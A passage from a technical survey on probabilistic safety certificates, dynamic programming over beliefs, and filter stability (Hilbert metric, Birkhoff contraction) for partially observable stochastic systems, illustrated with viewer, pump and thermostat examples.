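The barrier conditions in the previous section limit the belief on every record of observations, however improbable. A designer often has a different question, which is how likely the hidden state is to be unsafe. An average connects the two. On each record, the weight that the belief puts on the unsafe states $Q_u$ is the probability of danger given that record. If we weight each record by its own probability and add up, we get the probability of danger before anyone has seen any readings:

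$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{q \in Q_u} b_t(q)\Bigr] = \Pr(q_t \in Q_u).$$

In the viewer example, the broadcaster starts from the uniform belief and shows advertisements. The three possible observations occur with probabilities 0.490, 0.350 and 0.160, and lead to probabilities of high interest of 0.093, 0.390 and 0.737 respectively. The weighted average probability of high interest is 0.300, the value the broadcaster predicted before counting any likes.

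If the belief in the unsafe states is at most $\lambda$ on every record, then its average over records is also at most $\lambda$. This average equals the true probability of being unsafe at that time, for any policy that acts on the record, provided that the model and the starting belief are right. The converse is false, because the average can be small while the belief is large on a few records. However, if the true probability of being unsafe is $p$, the belief reaches $\lambda$ with probability at most $p/\lambda$, since otherwise those records alone would push the average above $p$.

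### A rare fault and three false alarms

Suppose a machine has a permanent fault with probability 0.001, and a sensor gives the right answer 95% of the time. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by $0.95/0.05 = 19$, and each quiet reading divides them by 19. The odds start at 1 to 999, so one alarm raises the belief in a fault to 0.019, a second to 0.265 and a third to 0.873.

A machine without a fault produces three alarms in a row with probability $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. The model allows this rare sequence, so no worst-case proof can establish a limit of 0.5 on the belief. Longer runs of alarms bring the belief arbitrarily close to 1, which rules out every limit below 1. Yet the probability of a fault is 0.001 at all times, because nothing in the model creates or repairs faults.

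The belief first exceeds the limit of 0.5 when alarms outnumber quiet readings by three. This eventually happens with probability 1 if the machine is faulty, and with probability $1/19^3$, or 1 in 6,859, if it is sound. The belief therefore ever exceeds 0.5 with probability $0.001 + 0.999/6859 = 0.00115$, and the machine is faulty in 87% of those cases.

The worst-case limit is pessimistic, but it is useful for decisions about a single machine. An operator who has just seen three alarms faces an 87% chance of a fault, and the figure of 0.001 is no help at that moment. The average matters when deciding whether to install a thousand such machines, but the decision to keep one of them running depends on the belief. A sensible requirement for that decision is that the policy never runs the machine while the belief exceeds 0.5. A policy that stops the machine after the third alarm meets this requirement,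 even though the belief itself breaks the limit.

### Safety over a whole run

Even if the belief in the unsafe state stays below a limit at every time, the system can still be likely to be unsafe at some point during a run. For example, suppose a system draws a new state independently every hour, each draw is unsafe with probability 0.05, and the sensor gives no information. The belief in the unsafe state is always 0.05, but over 50 hours the system is unsafe at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

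In 2013, Ding, Abate and Tomlin, in *Optimal Control of Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, dealt with this by adding one bit of memory to the hidden state. The bit $h_t$ starts at 1 and follows the rule

$$h_{t+1} = \begin{cases} h_t & \text{if } q_t \text{ is safe,} \\ 0 & \text{if } q_t \text{ is unsafe.} \end{cases}$$

Once the bit is 0, it stays 0. The run is safe up to time $N$ exactly when $h_N = 1$ and the state at time $N$ is safe. This turns a requirement about the whole run into one about a single time, but doubles the number of hidden states.

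The system can be modelled as entering an absorbing condition, "has been unsafe", when it first becomes unsafe. The probability of this condition never decreases over time, so a bound on it at the deadline also holds at every earlier time. Adding this condition also fixes a weakness of barrier certificates for a fixed deadline, which otherwise allow the system to be unsafe earlier. If a certificate shows that the belief in "has been unsafe" is at most $\lambda$ at the deadline for every observation sequence, then the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\lambda$.

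### Supermartingale certificates

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. It may rise on some observations as long as it falls enough on others, and this is what a certificate needs if it is to tolerate rare false alarms. For beliefs, the conditions on a function $v$ are

1. $v(b) \ge 0$ at every belief,
2. $v(b) \ge 1$ at every unsafe belief, and
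3. $\displaystyle\sum_z \bigl(\mathbf{1}^\top M_{a,z}\, b\bigr)\, v\bigl(f_a(b,z)\bigr) \le v(b)$ at every safe belief $b$ and for every action $a$ that the policy may take there.

The sum runs over the observations that can occur, and each $v$ term is weighted by the probability of its observation. The probability that the belief ever becomes unsafe is then at most $v(b_0)$.

To prove this bound, we stop each run the first time its belief is unsafe. The expected value of $v$ along the stopped runs never rises, so at any time $T$ it is at most $v(b_0)$. At that time, $v$ is at least 1 on every stopped run that has become unsafe and at least 0 on the others, so the probability of having become unsafe by time $T$ is at most $v(b_0)$. This holds for every $T$, so the probability of ever becoming unsafe is also at most $v(b_0)$. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*,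 trace the idea to a 1967 book by Kushner on stochastic stability.

The function $v(b) = 2b$ is a simple certificate for the rare fault. The fault is permanent, so the expected next belief equals the present one, and $v$ meets all three conditions for the limit of 0.5. It shows that the probability of the belief ever exceeding 0.5 is at most 0.002. The exact probability was 0.00115. The bound is loose because the certificate treats every crossing as if it ended just above 0.5, while the belief actually jumps from 0.265 to 0.873.

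If noise keeps disturbing the system, the probability that it eventually reaches the unsafe set may be 1. Every valid $v$ is then at least 1 at the start, so a certificate for an infinite run is useless. Such systems need a certificate for a finite time horizon.

### Linear certificates and the missing sensor

Condition 3 contains the belief update, with its awkward denominator. For a linear function $v(b) = w \cdot b$, the denominator disappears. The update divides by the probability of the observation, and the expectation multiplies by the same probability:

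$$\sum_z \bigl(\mathbf{1}^\top M_{a,z}\, b\bigr)\, \frac{w^\top M_{a,z}\, b}{\mathbf{1}^\top M_{a,z}\, b} = w^\top \sum_z D_{a,z} T_a\, b = w^\top T_a\, b .$$

The last step uses the fact that the likelihoods of all observations sum to one in each state. If any action is allowed, the condition must hold at every belief, and for a linear expression it is enough to check the corners of the simplex. It becomes

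$$\sum_{q'} w(q')\, T(q,a,q') \le w(q) \quad \text{for every state } q \text{ and action } a .$$

Each pair of state and action gives one inequality, and a linear programme can search for $w$. If $w = 1$ for "has been unsafe" and $w \ge 0$ elsewhere, then $w \cdot b_0$ bounds the probability that the hidden state is ever unsafe, and $w \cdot b_0 / \lambda$ bounds the probability that the belief in danger ever exceeds $\lambda$. No observation appears in the inequalities, so one absorbing state can stand for all the states in which the system has already failed.

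The drawback is that a linear certificate does not depend on the sensor. Its inequalities are the same as those for policies that see the hidden state, so its bound also covers those policies and can never be lower than the probability of reaching the unsafe set under the most dangerous of them. In the nine-state model of Bork and colleagues, for example, a policy that sees the hidden state reaches the chosen set with certainty, so a linear certificate for every policy cannot give a bound below 1.

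Polynomials of higher degree can use the observations, but the condition then contains denominators again. For degree $d$, each observation leaves a denominator raised to the power $d-1$, and clearing them all gives an inequality of degree $d + |Z|(d-1)$. For the viewer, a quadratic certificate gives an inequality of degree 5, whereas the worst-case condition gives a separate inequality of degree 4 for each observation.

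In the viewer example, the linear form gives a quick bound on the probability of high interest at any one time. At best, a policy shows advertisements to a viewer with low interest, who then becomes highly interested with probability 0.2, and withholds them from a viewer with high interest, who stays highly interested with probability 0.7. Medium interest turns into high interest with probability 0.1 in both cases. The expected next probability of high interest is therefore at most $0.2 + 0.5\,b(q_3)$. Applying this bound repeatedly from the uniform belief shows that the probability stays below 0.4 at all times under every policy. This limit applies to the average over observation records, and a broadcaster can still become 90% sure of high interest on some of them.

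Knowing the policy can improve the bound even from a linear function. The operator runs the pump only while the fault probability is below 0.5, so before the next reading that probability is at most $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$. After a repair it is at most 0.1. The pump is therefore faulty in any given hour with probability at most 0.525, although the belief can rise to 0.89. Without the repair rule, no bound below 1 holds for all hours.

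Whole runs need weights that change with time. Suppose the viewer is known to start with low interest, and the question is whether interest becomes high at any point in the next five steps. Let $w_t(q)$ be the weight of state $q$ at time $t$, with weight 1 for "has been high", and require

$$\sum_{q'} w_{t+1}(q')\, T(q,a,q') \le w_t(q)$$

for low and medium interest and for both actions. Five steps give 20 inequalities. The table lists the smallest weights that satisfy them.

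| Steps left | Weight of low interest | Weight of medium interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.431 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.515 | 0.428 |
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.511 |

Under any policy, the probability that interest becomes high within five steps is therefore at most 0.586. The bound is exact because showing advertisements at every step attains it. That policy does not depend on the likes, so ignoring the sensor does not loosen the bound in this case.

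### Dynamic programming over beliefs

The table's weights come from working backwards from the deadline, which is the method known as dynamic programming. Ding and colleagues apply it to the belief itself, so that the observations count. Let $\tilde b$ be the belief over the hidden state together with the memory bit. At the deadline $N$, its value $V_N(\tilde b)$ is the weight it puts on runs that are safe so far and safe now. At earlier times,

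$$V_t(\tilde b) = \max_a \sum_z \Pr(z \mid \tilde b, a)\; V_{t+1}\bigl(f_a(\tilde b, z)\bigr).$$

The value at the start is the highest probability of a safe run that any policy can achieve, and a policy that takes the maximising actions achieves it. This differs from a certificate that holds for every policy. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the guarantee for the most dangerous policy, and replacing it with a given policy's action gives the exact probability that a run under that policy is safe.

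The method also applies to partially observable stochastic hybrid systems, whose hidden state has both continuous and discrete parts. The motivating example is heating and ventilation in a large building, where temperatures vary continuously, valves and pumps switch, and nobody directly measures the heat from occupants.

Their worked example is much smaller, with four states in a row, of which only the middle two are safe. At each step, the controller moves the system one place left or right, except that moving outwards from an end state leaves it there. The sensor reports which half of the row the system is in and is correct with probability $c$. The system starts in one of the middle states with probability $s$, and is equally likely to start in either half. Unlike in the earlier examples, the controller gets a reading before its first action.

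The highest probability of a safe run is $cs$ for every deadline of at least one step. After reading "left", the controller moves right, which takes the system to the right middle state if the reading was correct and out of the safe middle if it was wrong. In the runs that are still safe, the controller can therefore determine the state exactly and alternate left and right forever without further risk. A run can fail only because of where it starts or because the first reading is wrong. A controller with direct access to the state would stay safe with probability $s$.

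The example also shows why the memory bit belongs in the belief. Suppose $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.4$, the first reading is "left", and the controller moves right. Before the next reading, the ordinary belief gives probability 0.54 to the left middle state and 0.36 to the right one. But every run in the left middle state began at the unsafe left end, and no action can make it safe again. A controller that uses the same rule with the ordinary belief would move right again after a second "left" reading, and would push the only runs that are still safe off the end. Over two steps, it keeps the run safe with probability 0.324 instead of 0.36. The ordinary belief is a sufficient statistic for predicting the future, but keeping the whole run safe also requires knowing which part of the belief comes from runs that are still safe.

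Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, reach nearly the same result without adding a memory bit. They write the safety of a run as a product of indicators, one for each time, which is 1 if every state is safe and 0 otherwise. The resulting update discards the unsafe part of the belief before each prediction and keeps the same distribution over surviving runs that the memory bit provides. They also warn that assuming perfect knowledge of the state may overestimate safety. In the row of four states, that assumption would give 0.4 instead of 0.36.

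Neither paper makes the recursion practical. With a continuous hidden state, the belief is a function over infinitely many points, and a computer cannot tabulate a value for every such function. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) offers two approximations. One divides the safe region into cells, which turns the problem into an ordinary POMDP. The other represents beliefs as mixtures of Gaussians and approximates the sharp edge of the safe region with smooth bumps. Both approximations then use a point-based planner.

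In this setting, a planner that samples beliefs still returns a valid lower bound on the best safety probability, along with a policy, because each alpha-vector it keeps is the value of a specific plan. The objection that Ahmadi and colleagues raise to point-based planners therefore does not apply to this step.

They test both methods on a thermostat. The controller receives the heater's true on/off state but only a noisy temperature reading, and the heater doesn't always respond to commands. The room loses heat to surroundings at 6 degrees, the heater adds 0.8 degrees per step, and the temperature has to stay between 17.5 and 22 degrees for five steps. The planner uses 40 sampled beliefs at each step.

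| Method | Temperature detail | Spacing of readings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 0.1 degrees | 1 degree | 50 s |
| Cells | 0.1 degrees | 0.1 degrees | 27 min |
| Cells | 0.01 degrees | 1 degree | 2.5 h |
| Cells | 0.01 degrees | 0.1 degrees | 30 h |
| Gaussian mixtures | 10 bumps | 1 degree | 6 min |
| Gaussian mixtures | 30 bumps | 0.5 degrees | 93 min |

All versions find almost the same policy, which initially turns the heater off if the mean of the starting belief is above about 18.7 degrees. The estimated safety probabilities are less reliable. They fell when Lesser and Oishi made the cells ten times finer, so the coarse estimates may have been too high. The lower bound holds for the approximate model, which can be safer than the real one because it divides the temperature into cells. Lesser and Oishi prove that the error shrinks in proportion to the cell size, so subtracting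 the error bound from the estimate would restore a true guarantee. They expect the methods to work for at most two or three continuous dimensions.

### Why the usual martingale conditions are too strict

Dynamic programming gives exact answers that are expensive, and a supermartingale gives a cheap bound. Chen and colleagues show how the two are related for systems with a deadline $T$. The usual certificate allows the function to rise slightly at each step. It requires $v \ge 0$ everywhere, $v \ge 1$ at unsafe states, and

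$$\mathbb{E}[v(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le \frac{v(x)}{\alpha} + \beta$$

at safe states, with constants $\alpha \ge 1$ and $0 \le \beta < 1$. If $\gamma = \alpha\beta - \alpha + 1$ is at least 0, the probability of becoming unsafe by time $T$ is at most

$$\frac{v(x_0)}{\alpha^T} + \beta \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \alpha^{-i}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, this is the plain supermartingale bound. (When $\gamma$ is negative, the usual theory falls back on a weaker bound.)

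Their proof works backwards from the deadline to show that the formula, with $T$ replaced by the number of steps left, is never below the exact risk. The exact risk is 1 at an unsafe state, so the formula must be at least 1 there at every step. The condition $\gamma \ge 0$ guarantees this even where $v$ is exactly 1. But $v$ is usually a polynomial that keeps growing beyond the edge of the safe region, and where it is well above 1, the condition is stricter than necessary. Chen and colleagues observe that at any unsafe state the formula steadily rises or steadily falls with the number of steps left, so they only need to check it with no steps left and with all $T$ steps left. The first check is the requirement $v \ge 1$, and the second is a new inequality that replaces $\gamma \ge 0$ and also allows $\alpha$ below 1.

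Their first experiment multiplies a number by a random factor between $-1.5$ and $0.5$ at each of 50 steps. The number starts at $-0.9$ and must stay between $-1$ and 1. The exact probability of failure is 0.2321. The table gives the bounds from polynomials of degree six.

| $\alpha$ | Usual condition | Relaxed condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5903 | 0.5896 |
| 1.002 | 0.6225 | 0.5891 |
| 1.006 | 0.6881 | 0.5900 |
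| 1.01 | 0.7428 | 0.5915 |

The optimisation needs a value of $\alpha$ in advance, and the result depends much less on that choice under the relaxed condition. With the best $\alpha$ for each condition, however, the relaxed condition improves the bound by only 0.0012, and both bounds are about two and a half times the exact risk. In the second experiment, a random walk over 20 steps, the relaxed condition does no better than the better of two existing methods. The paper does remove some strictness, but most of the gap between the bounds and the exact risk in the first experiment arises because a single function of limited degree has to cover all 50 steps.

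The viewer example shows the same loss on a small scale. With weights of 0.153 for low interest, 0 for medium and 1 for high, and with $1/\alpha = 0.854$ and $\beta = 0.146$, the usual formula bounds the probability of high interest within five steps by 0.615, while the weights that change with time gave a bound of 0.586. Relaxing the condition on unsafe states doesn't improve the bound from these weights, because the new inequality reduces to $\gamma \ge 0$ when $v$ is exactly 1 at every unsafe state.

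The proof uses only the transition probabilities, so it also applies to beliefs. The paper's sum-of-squares search does not apply directly, because it assumes that the next state is a polynomial in the current one, whereas a belief update is a ratio and the policy adds jumps.

### Certificates from samples

A designer who can't write down the transition probabilities may still be able to simulate the system or record it. Xue, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, impose the certificate's condition only at randomly drawn states instead of at every state, which leaves a linear programme to solve. They call the result a PAC barrier certificate, after the "probably approximately correct" framework of learning theory. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately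 Safe Guarantees*, build certificates for learned policies from sampled runs.

Such a guarantee contains two probabilities. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the probability that the condition fails on a new sample. The confidence accounts for the randomness of the samples used to build the certificate. A confidence of 99.9% means that if many teams repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples, at most one in a thousand would get a certificate that misses the tolerance, which is different from saying that the system is safe with probability 99.9%.

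If a certificate chosen in advance fails on more than 1% of samples, it passes 688 independent tests with probability below $0.99^{688}$, which is just under 0.001. So 688 passes without a failure show, with 99.9% confidence, that the certificate fails on at most 1% of samples. A certificate fitted to the same samples needs more of them, because fitting favours functions that happen to pass. A linear programme with three unknown coefficients needs about 1,120 samples under the standard result for such sampled programmes.

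The guarantee depends on what is sampled. If the samples are whole runs, a tolerance of 1% means that at most 1% of new runs break the condition. If they are single states, the condition may fail on 1% of the states, and a run could spend most of its time among them. Even if each step of a run is distributed like the samples, adding up the 1% risk over 100 steps bounds the chance of failure only by 100%, which is no guarantee.

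The tolerance also has to be smaller than the probability of the failure being ruled out. The eleven readings that take the pump's fault probability to 0.89 have a probability of about 1 in 35,000, so a certificate with a tolerance of 1% cannot rule them out. Ruling out failures that rare with the same confidence takes about 240,000 runs with no failures. A simulator has access to the hidden state, so one could use those runs to count unsafe outcomes directly, but a certificate also describes a region of states from which the policy behaves safely, to within the tolerance.

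Prashant and Easwaran use that region to improve the policy. They compute two certificates with different tolerances, so that the stricter one's region lies inside the more lenient one's. They treat states between the two regions as tentatively unsafe. A variational autoencoder (a neural network that compresses states into a few numbers and can generate new ones) produces more such states, and the policy trains on them. Training changes the policy and therefore its runs, so the guarantee for the improved policy needs new samples.

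Their guarantee also assumes that runs in deployment follow the same distribution as the sampled ones. This assumption takes the place of the whole model, though they describe it as trivial. If the sensor on the machine with the rare fault is right 95% of the time in the simulator but 90% of the time in the field, a sound machine gives three alarms in a row eight times as often in the field as in the samples, and the stated tolerance no longer applies.

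## Stability: whether beliefs settle and forget their starting point

In the introduction, two monitors of the same running pump started with different beliefs and nearly agreed after two quiet hours. Control theory's standard tools for proving stability test whether a system returns to a resting point, which beliefs rarely do. A related property, contraction, does apply to beliefs.

### How switching can destabilise stable modes

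Consider two modes that act on a pair of numbers, for some constant $c > 0$:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & c \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ c & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Applying either mode twice in a row gives zero, so each mode is stable on its own for any $c$. But with $c = 2$, alternating $B$ and $A$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,2)$, then $(4,0)$, then $(0,8)$, doubling the size of the state at every step. With $c = 1$, $A$ and $B$ are the matrices for the alternating readings in the two-state example from *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*.

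The *joint spectral radius* measures the fastest growth that any sequence of modes can produce. For a set of matrices $A_1, \dots, A_m$, it is

$$\rho = \lim_{k \to \infty}\ \max_{i_1, \dots, i_k} \bigl\| A_{i_k} \cdots A_{i_1} \bigr\|^{1/k}.$$

A switched linear system is stable under arbitrary switching exactly when $\rho < 1$, and every run then shrinks to zero at an exponential rate. In the example, $\rho = c$ even though both matrices have spectral radius zero. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) explains that semidefinite programmes can compute upper bounds on $\rho$. Any upper bound below one proves stability.

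A *common Lyapunov function* is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step in every mode. For $c < 1$, $V(x) = \max(|x_1|, |x_2|)$ is such a function, because both modes multiply it by at most $c$. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) report in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that a switched linear system has a common Lyapunov function if and only if it is exponentially stable under arbitrary switching. The function need not be quadratic, and its level curves can be arbitrarily complex, so a numerical search may miss it.

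For $c = 2$ there is no common Lyapunov function, but restricting the switching can still make the system stable. A *minimum dwell time* requires the system to stay in each mode for a certain time before it switches again. Two steps are enough here, because the state is then zero. For linear systems in continuous time, the survey gives a formula by Hespanha and Morse that needs only an average dwell time of

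$$\bar\tau = \frac{\log \mu}{2(\lambda_0 - \lambda)}.$$

Each mode has its own quadratic Lyapunov function, which decreases at a rate of at least $2\lambda_0$ while that mode is active. Switching to another mode's function can multiply the value by at most $\mu$. If switches are far enough apart on average, the decreases more than offset these increases, and the state shrinks at rate $\lambda$. The formula for this spacing often requires more time between switches than necessary, and in 2007 Shorten and colleagues knew of no general method for finding the shortest sufficient dwell time, even for simple systems.

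The method of *multiple Lyapunov functions* restricts the states at which the system may switch modes. Branicky's 1994 theorem gives each mode $i$ a function $V_i$ that does not rise while the mode is active. The system may enter mode $i$ only if $V_i$ is no higher than when it last left that mode. In the example with $c = 2$, the function $V_A(x) = |x_1| + 3|x_2|$ falls whenever $A$ acts on a non-zero state. If mode $A$ starts at $(0,1)$, $V_A$ falls from 3 to 2. One step of $B$ then moves the state to $(0,4)$, where $V_A$ is 12, so the rule forbids a return to $A$. Branicky's condition compares values of the same function at two times, whereas the crossing condition for barrier certificates compares the functions of two neighbouring regions at a single step.

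### Why beliefs do not settle

These tools assume that all modes share a resting point. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) states this assumption for dwell-time theory. Belief updates generally don't share one. The viewer's belief, for example, has a different limit under repeated $z_3$ than under repeated $z_1$. A minimum dwell time would not help, because it only limits how often the broadcaster changes actions, and the number of likes would still vary.

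It would be undesirable for beliefs to converge to one point whatever the readings were, because the monitor would then have stopped using information from its sensor. The exceptions are models in which the hidden state stops changing and the readings eventually reveal it.

The linear form of the update does not avoid the problem either. The joint spectral radius $\rho$ of the viewer's six matrices $M_{a,z}$ is between 0.70 and 0.75, so the unnormalised belief always shrinks to zero, but this only means that any particular long record is improbable. For example, if the hidden state never changes and the sensor is a fair coin, every update halves the unnormalised belief, so $\rho = 0.5$, but the normalised belief never changes.

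The belief update is *contracting* if two beliefs that receive the same actions and observations move closer together. The belief then eventually depends only on recent events. This is called *filter stability* or *forgetting* in the literature on hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions.

### A distance that ignores the sensor

Measuring contraction requires a distance between beliefs. An obvious choice is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same set of states. But an observation can increase it. Suppose two monitors assign probabilities of 0.10 and 0.30 to a fault in the pump. After an alarm, these become 0.47 and 0.77, so the total variation grows from 0.20 to 0.30.

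The *Hilbert projective metric* compares ratios instead. For two beliefs with positive entries, it is

$$h(b,b') = \log \frac{\max_q\, b(q)/b'(q)}{\min_q\, b(q)/b'(q)}.$$

With two states, the Hilbert distance between two beliefs is the difference in their log-odds. The alarm multiplies both monitors' odds of a fault by 8, so the distance between their beliefs stays at 1.35.

The same holds for any number of states. Weighting by a positive likelihood $O(q,a,z)$ multiplies $b(q)$ and $b'(q)$ by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. Normalising changes all the ratios by one common factor, which cancels in the formula. Neither operation affects the distance, so any contraction has to come from the remaining step of the belief update, prediction.

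For the prediction step, Birkhoff's theorem gives the best possible factor. If every entry of a matrix $M$ is positive, then

$$h(Mb, Mb') \le \tanh(H/4)\; h(b,b'), \qquad H = \log \max_{i,j,k,l} \frac{M_{ij}\,M_{kl}}{M_{il}\,M_{kj}}.$$

The fraction is called a cross-ratio, and $H$ is the largest Hilbert distance between any two beliefs after the update. Multiplying a row of $M$ by a constant scales the top and bottom of each cross-ratio equally, so the cross-ratio doesn't change. The matrix $M_{a,z} = D_{a,z}T_a$ therefore has the same contraction factor as $T_a$, whatever the observation. *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* uses this property and the fact that contraction factors, unlike spectral radii, multiply over successive steps.

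*Sequential Bayesian inference for static parameters in dynamic state space models* (2014) credits this approach to filter stability to Atar and Zeitouni (1997) and to LeGland and Oudjane (2004). *Exponential contractions and robustness for approximate Wonham filters* (2023) derives an explicit rate for a continuous-time filter that starts from the wrong belief. *On the Projective Geometry of Kalman Filter* (2015) interprets a known contraction result for the Kalman filter as a special case of the fact that filtering never increases the Hilbert distance.

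### How fast the viewer's model forgets

Without advertisements, the largest cross-ratio in the viewer's transition matrix comes from low and high interest, which tend to persist:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.1} = 56, \qquad \tanh\!\left(\frac{\log 56}{4}\right) = \frac{\sqrt{56}-1}{\sqrt{56}+1} \approx 0.76 .$$

With advertisements, the largest cross-ratio is $0.6 \times 0.6/(0.2 \times 0.1) = 18$, and the factor is 0.62. Each step therefore reduces the Hilbert distance by at least 24% without advertisements and at least 38% with them. The bound of 0.76 per step holds for every policy.

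To turn this into a statement about probabilities, one can use the fact that the total variation between two beliefs is at most $\tanh(h/4)$. After one update, any two beliefs are at most $\log 56 \approx 4.03$ apart, even if they began as certainty of different states. After $n$ updates, their probabilities for any set of states therefore differ by at most

$$\varepsilon_n = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac14 \cdot 4.03 \times 0.764^{\,n-1}\right).$$

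The bound is 0.089 after ten steps and 0.006 after twenty. The table compares it with an actual pair of beliefs, one starting with probability 1 on low interest and the other with probability 1 on high interest. In this comparison, the broadcaster shows no advertisements and observes $z_2$ at every step.

| Steps | Actual difference in the probability of high interest | Bound $\varepsilon_n$ |
|---|---|---|
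| 1 | 0.527 | 0.764 |
| 2 | 0.249 | 0.646 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.528 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.421 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.330 |

On this record, the actual difference falls much faster than the bound, which must hold for every record and for the worst pair of beliefs at each step.

If beliefs forget their starting point, designers can use an invented starting belief. Let $b'$ be the belief the deployed policy computes from it, and $b$ the belief that the true starting probabilities would give. Both are updated with the same actions and readings, so they differ by at most $\varepsilon_n$ after $n$ steps. If a barrier certificate limits the unsafe probability under $b'$ to $\lambda$, the correct unsafe probability given those actions and readings is at most $\lambda + \varepsilon_n$. This holds for any policy, provided the transition and observation probabilities are right.

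### When some transitions are impossible

If the transition matrix contains a zero, a cross-ratio can be infinite. Birkhoff's factor is then 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the distance does not grow. The running pump's matrix contains a zero because a faulty pump never recovers by itself. Suppose two monitors initially assign the pump fault probabilities of 0.10 and 0.30, and the pump then runs for three hours, with an alarm at the end of each hour. The fault probabilities become 0.990 and 0.997, which are almost equal, but the Hilbert distance only falls from 1.35 to 1.06. Further alarms bring the probabilities closer together but leave the distance at about 1.06.

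The product of several steps' matrices may have no zeros even if each matrix has some. *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* states that forgetting is exponential if all likelihoods are positive and the transition matrix is *primitive*, meaning that some power of it has only positive entries. The proof applies Birkhoff's theorem to blocks of steps. The pump's matrices are not primitive, because running never fixes a fault and repair never causes one. But an hour of running followed by an hour of repair can lead from either state to either state. Over those two hours, the Hilbert distance is multiplied by at most 0.31 if the first reading is an alarm, and by at most 0.81 if it is quiet. The first reading matters because it comes between the two predictions. With several actions, it is not enough for each transition matrix to be primitive, since a product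 of different primitive matrices may contain zeros however long it is.

*Scalable Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference of Free Energy Landscapes and Emission Functions* (2026) extends the block argument to a continuous hidden state, assuming the same bound on the transitions at every step. The paper includes machine-checked proofs, but they omit the part that depends on Birkhoff's theorem because Mathlib, the proof library it uses, does not contain the theorem. A fully machine-checked guarantee of forgetting would require formalising the theorem first.

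This approach can't show forgetting for the permanent fault from the previous section, because the hidden state never changes and so the Hilbert distance never shrinks. If one operator starts with a fault probability of 0.001 and another with 0.01, their odds always differ by a factor of 10, and after three alarms their beliefs are 0.87 and 0.99. With enough sensor readings, however, both operators become nearly certain of the machine's true condition. Forgetting can therefore come from the sensor readings as well as from the transitions, but the Hilbert metric doesn't capture the forgetting that comes from the readings.

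### One policy, two starting beliefs

Contraction compares beliefs updated under the same actions. If two copies of a system each apply the policy to their own belief, the jumps at the policy's boundaries can make their beliefs diverge. For example, an operator with a fault probability of 0.499 runs the pump, and one with 0.501 repairs it. If both then observe an alarm, their fault probabilities become 0.90 and 0.30. The difference has grown from 0.002 to 0.60 in an hour, and no contraction factor for the individual modes rules this out.

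This does not undermine the bound on the invented starting belief, which concerns two calculations about the same pump. The calculations converge, but the operator may already have acted on the invented belief and run a pump that they would have sent for repair under the correct one. Forgetting the starting belief makes later beliefs accurate, but it does not undo the effects of earlier actions on the hidden state.

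A proof that the closed loop itself forgets its starting point has to account for the boundaries. One option is to show that the two beliefs eventually stay on the same side. Another is to allow a jump at each disagreement and prove that disagreements are rare enough for contraction to offset the jumps, much as the average dwell-time formula balances jumps against falls.

### Policies that use only recent history

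If beliefs forget their starting point, a policy can drop old observations. A *finite-history policy* keeps the last $N$ actions and observations, computes an approximate belief from them using a fixed starting belief, and acts on that approximate belief. There are at most $(|A||Z|)^N$ such histories, so the planning problem becomes an ordinary decision process with finitely many states.

The error follows from the forgetting bound. Suppose rewards are between 0 and $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ applies at each step, and the approximate belief is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in total variation. The expected reward at each step is then wrong by at most $R\varepsilon$, and the probabilities of the next observation are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Adding up these errors over all future steps shows that the best finite-history policy for the approximate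 model loses at most

$$\frac{2R\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy that uses the full history.

For the viewer with $\gamma = 0.95$, keeping the loss within 1% of the largest possible total reward requires $\varepsilon = 0.00025$. With the bound of 0.76 per step, this requires a history of 32 steps, and there are about $8 \times 10^{24}$ such histories. If an approximate belief within 0.1 of the true one is enough, ten steps suffice, but there are still about 60 million histories of that length. The history length grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, but the number of histories grows exponentially with that length.

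Kara and Yüksel developed this approach in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) and applied it to learning in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021). Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action from experience, and here it treats the recent history as the state. The learned policy is near-optimal if the filter is stable in total variation, either at an exponential rate or without any specified rate. Kara and Yüksel contrast this with earlier work that needed a restrictive condition on the sensor and obtained only a polynomial rate. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) sharpens the error bounds, and *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) extends the approach to continuous spaces.

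One sufficient condition for exponential stability in total variation uses the *Dobrushin coefficient* $\delta$, the smallest overlap between the distributions that any two states produce. Prediction multiplies the total variation distance between two beliefs by at most $1-\delta(T)$. If one of the beliefs is correct, the observation update multiplies this distance by at most $2-\delta(O)$ on average. If the product of these factors is below one for every action, the expected distance shrinks exponentially.

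| Model and action | Birkhoff factor | Dobrushin product |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer, no advertisements | 0.76 | 1.19 |
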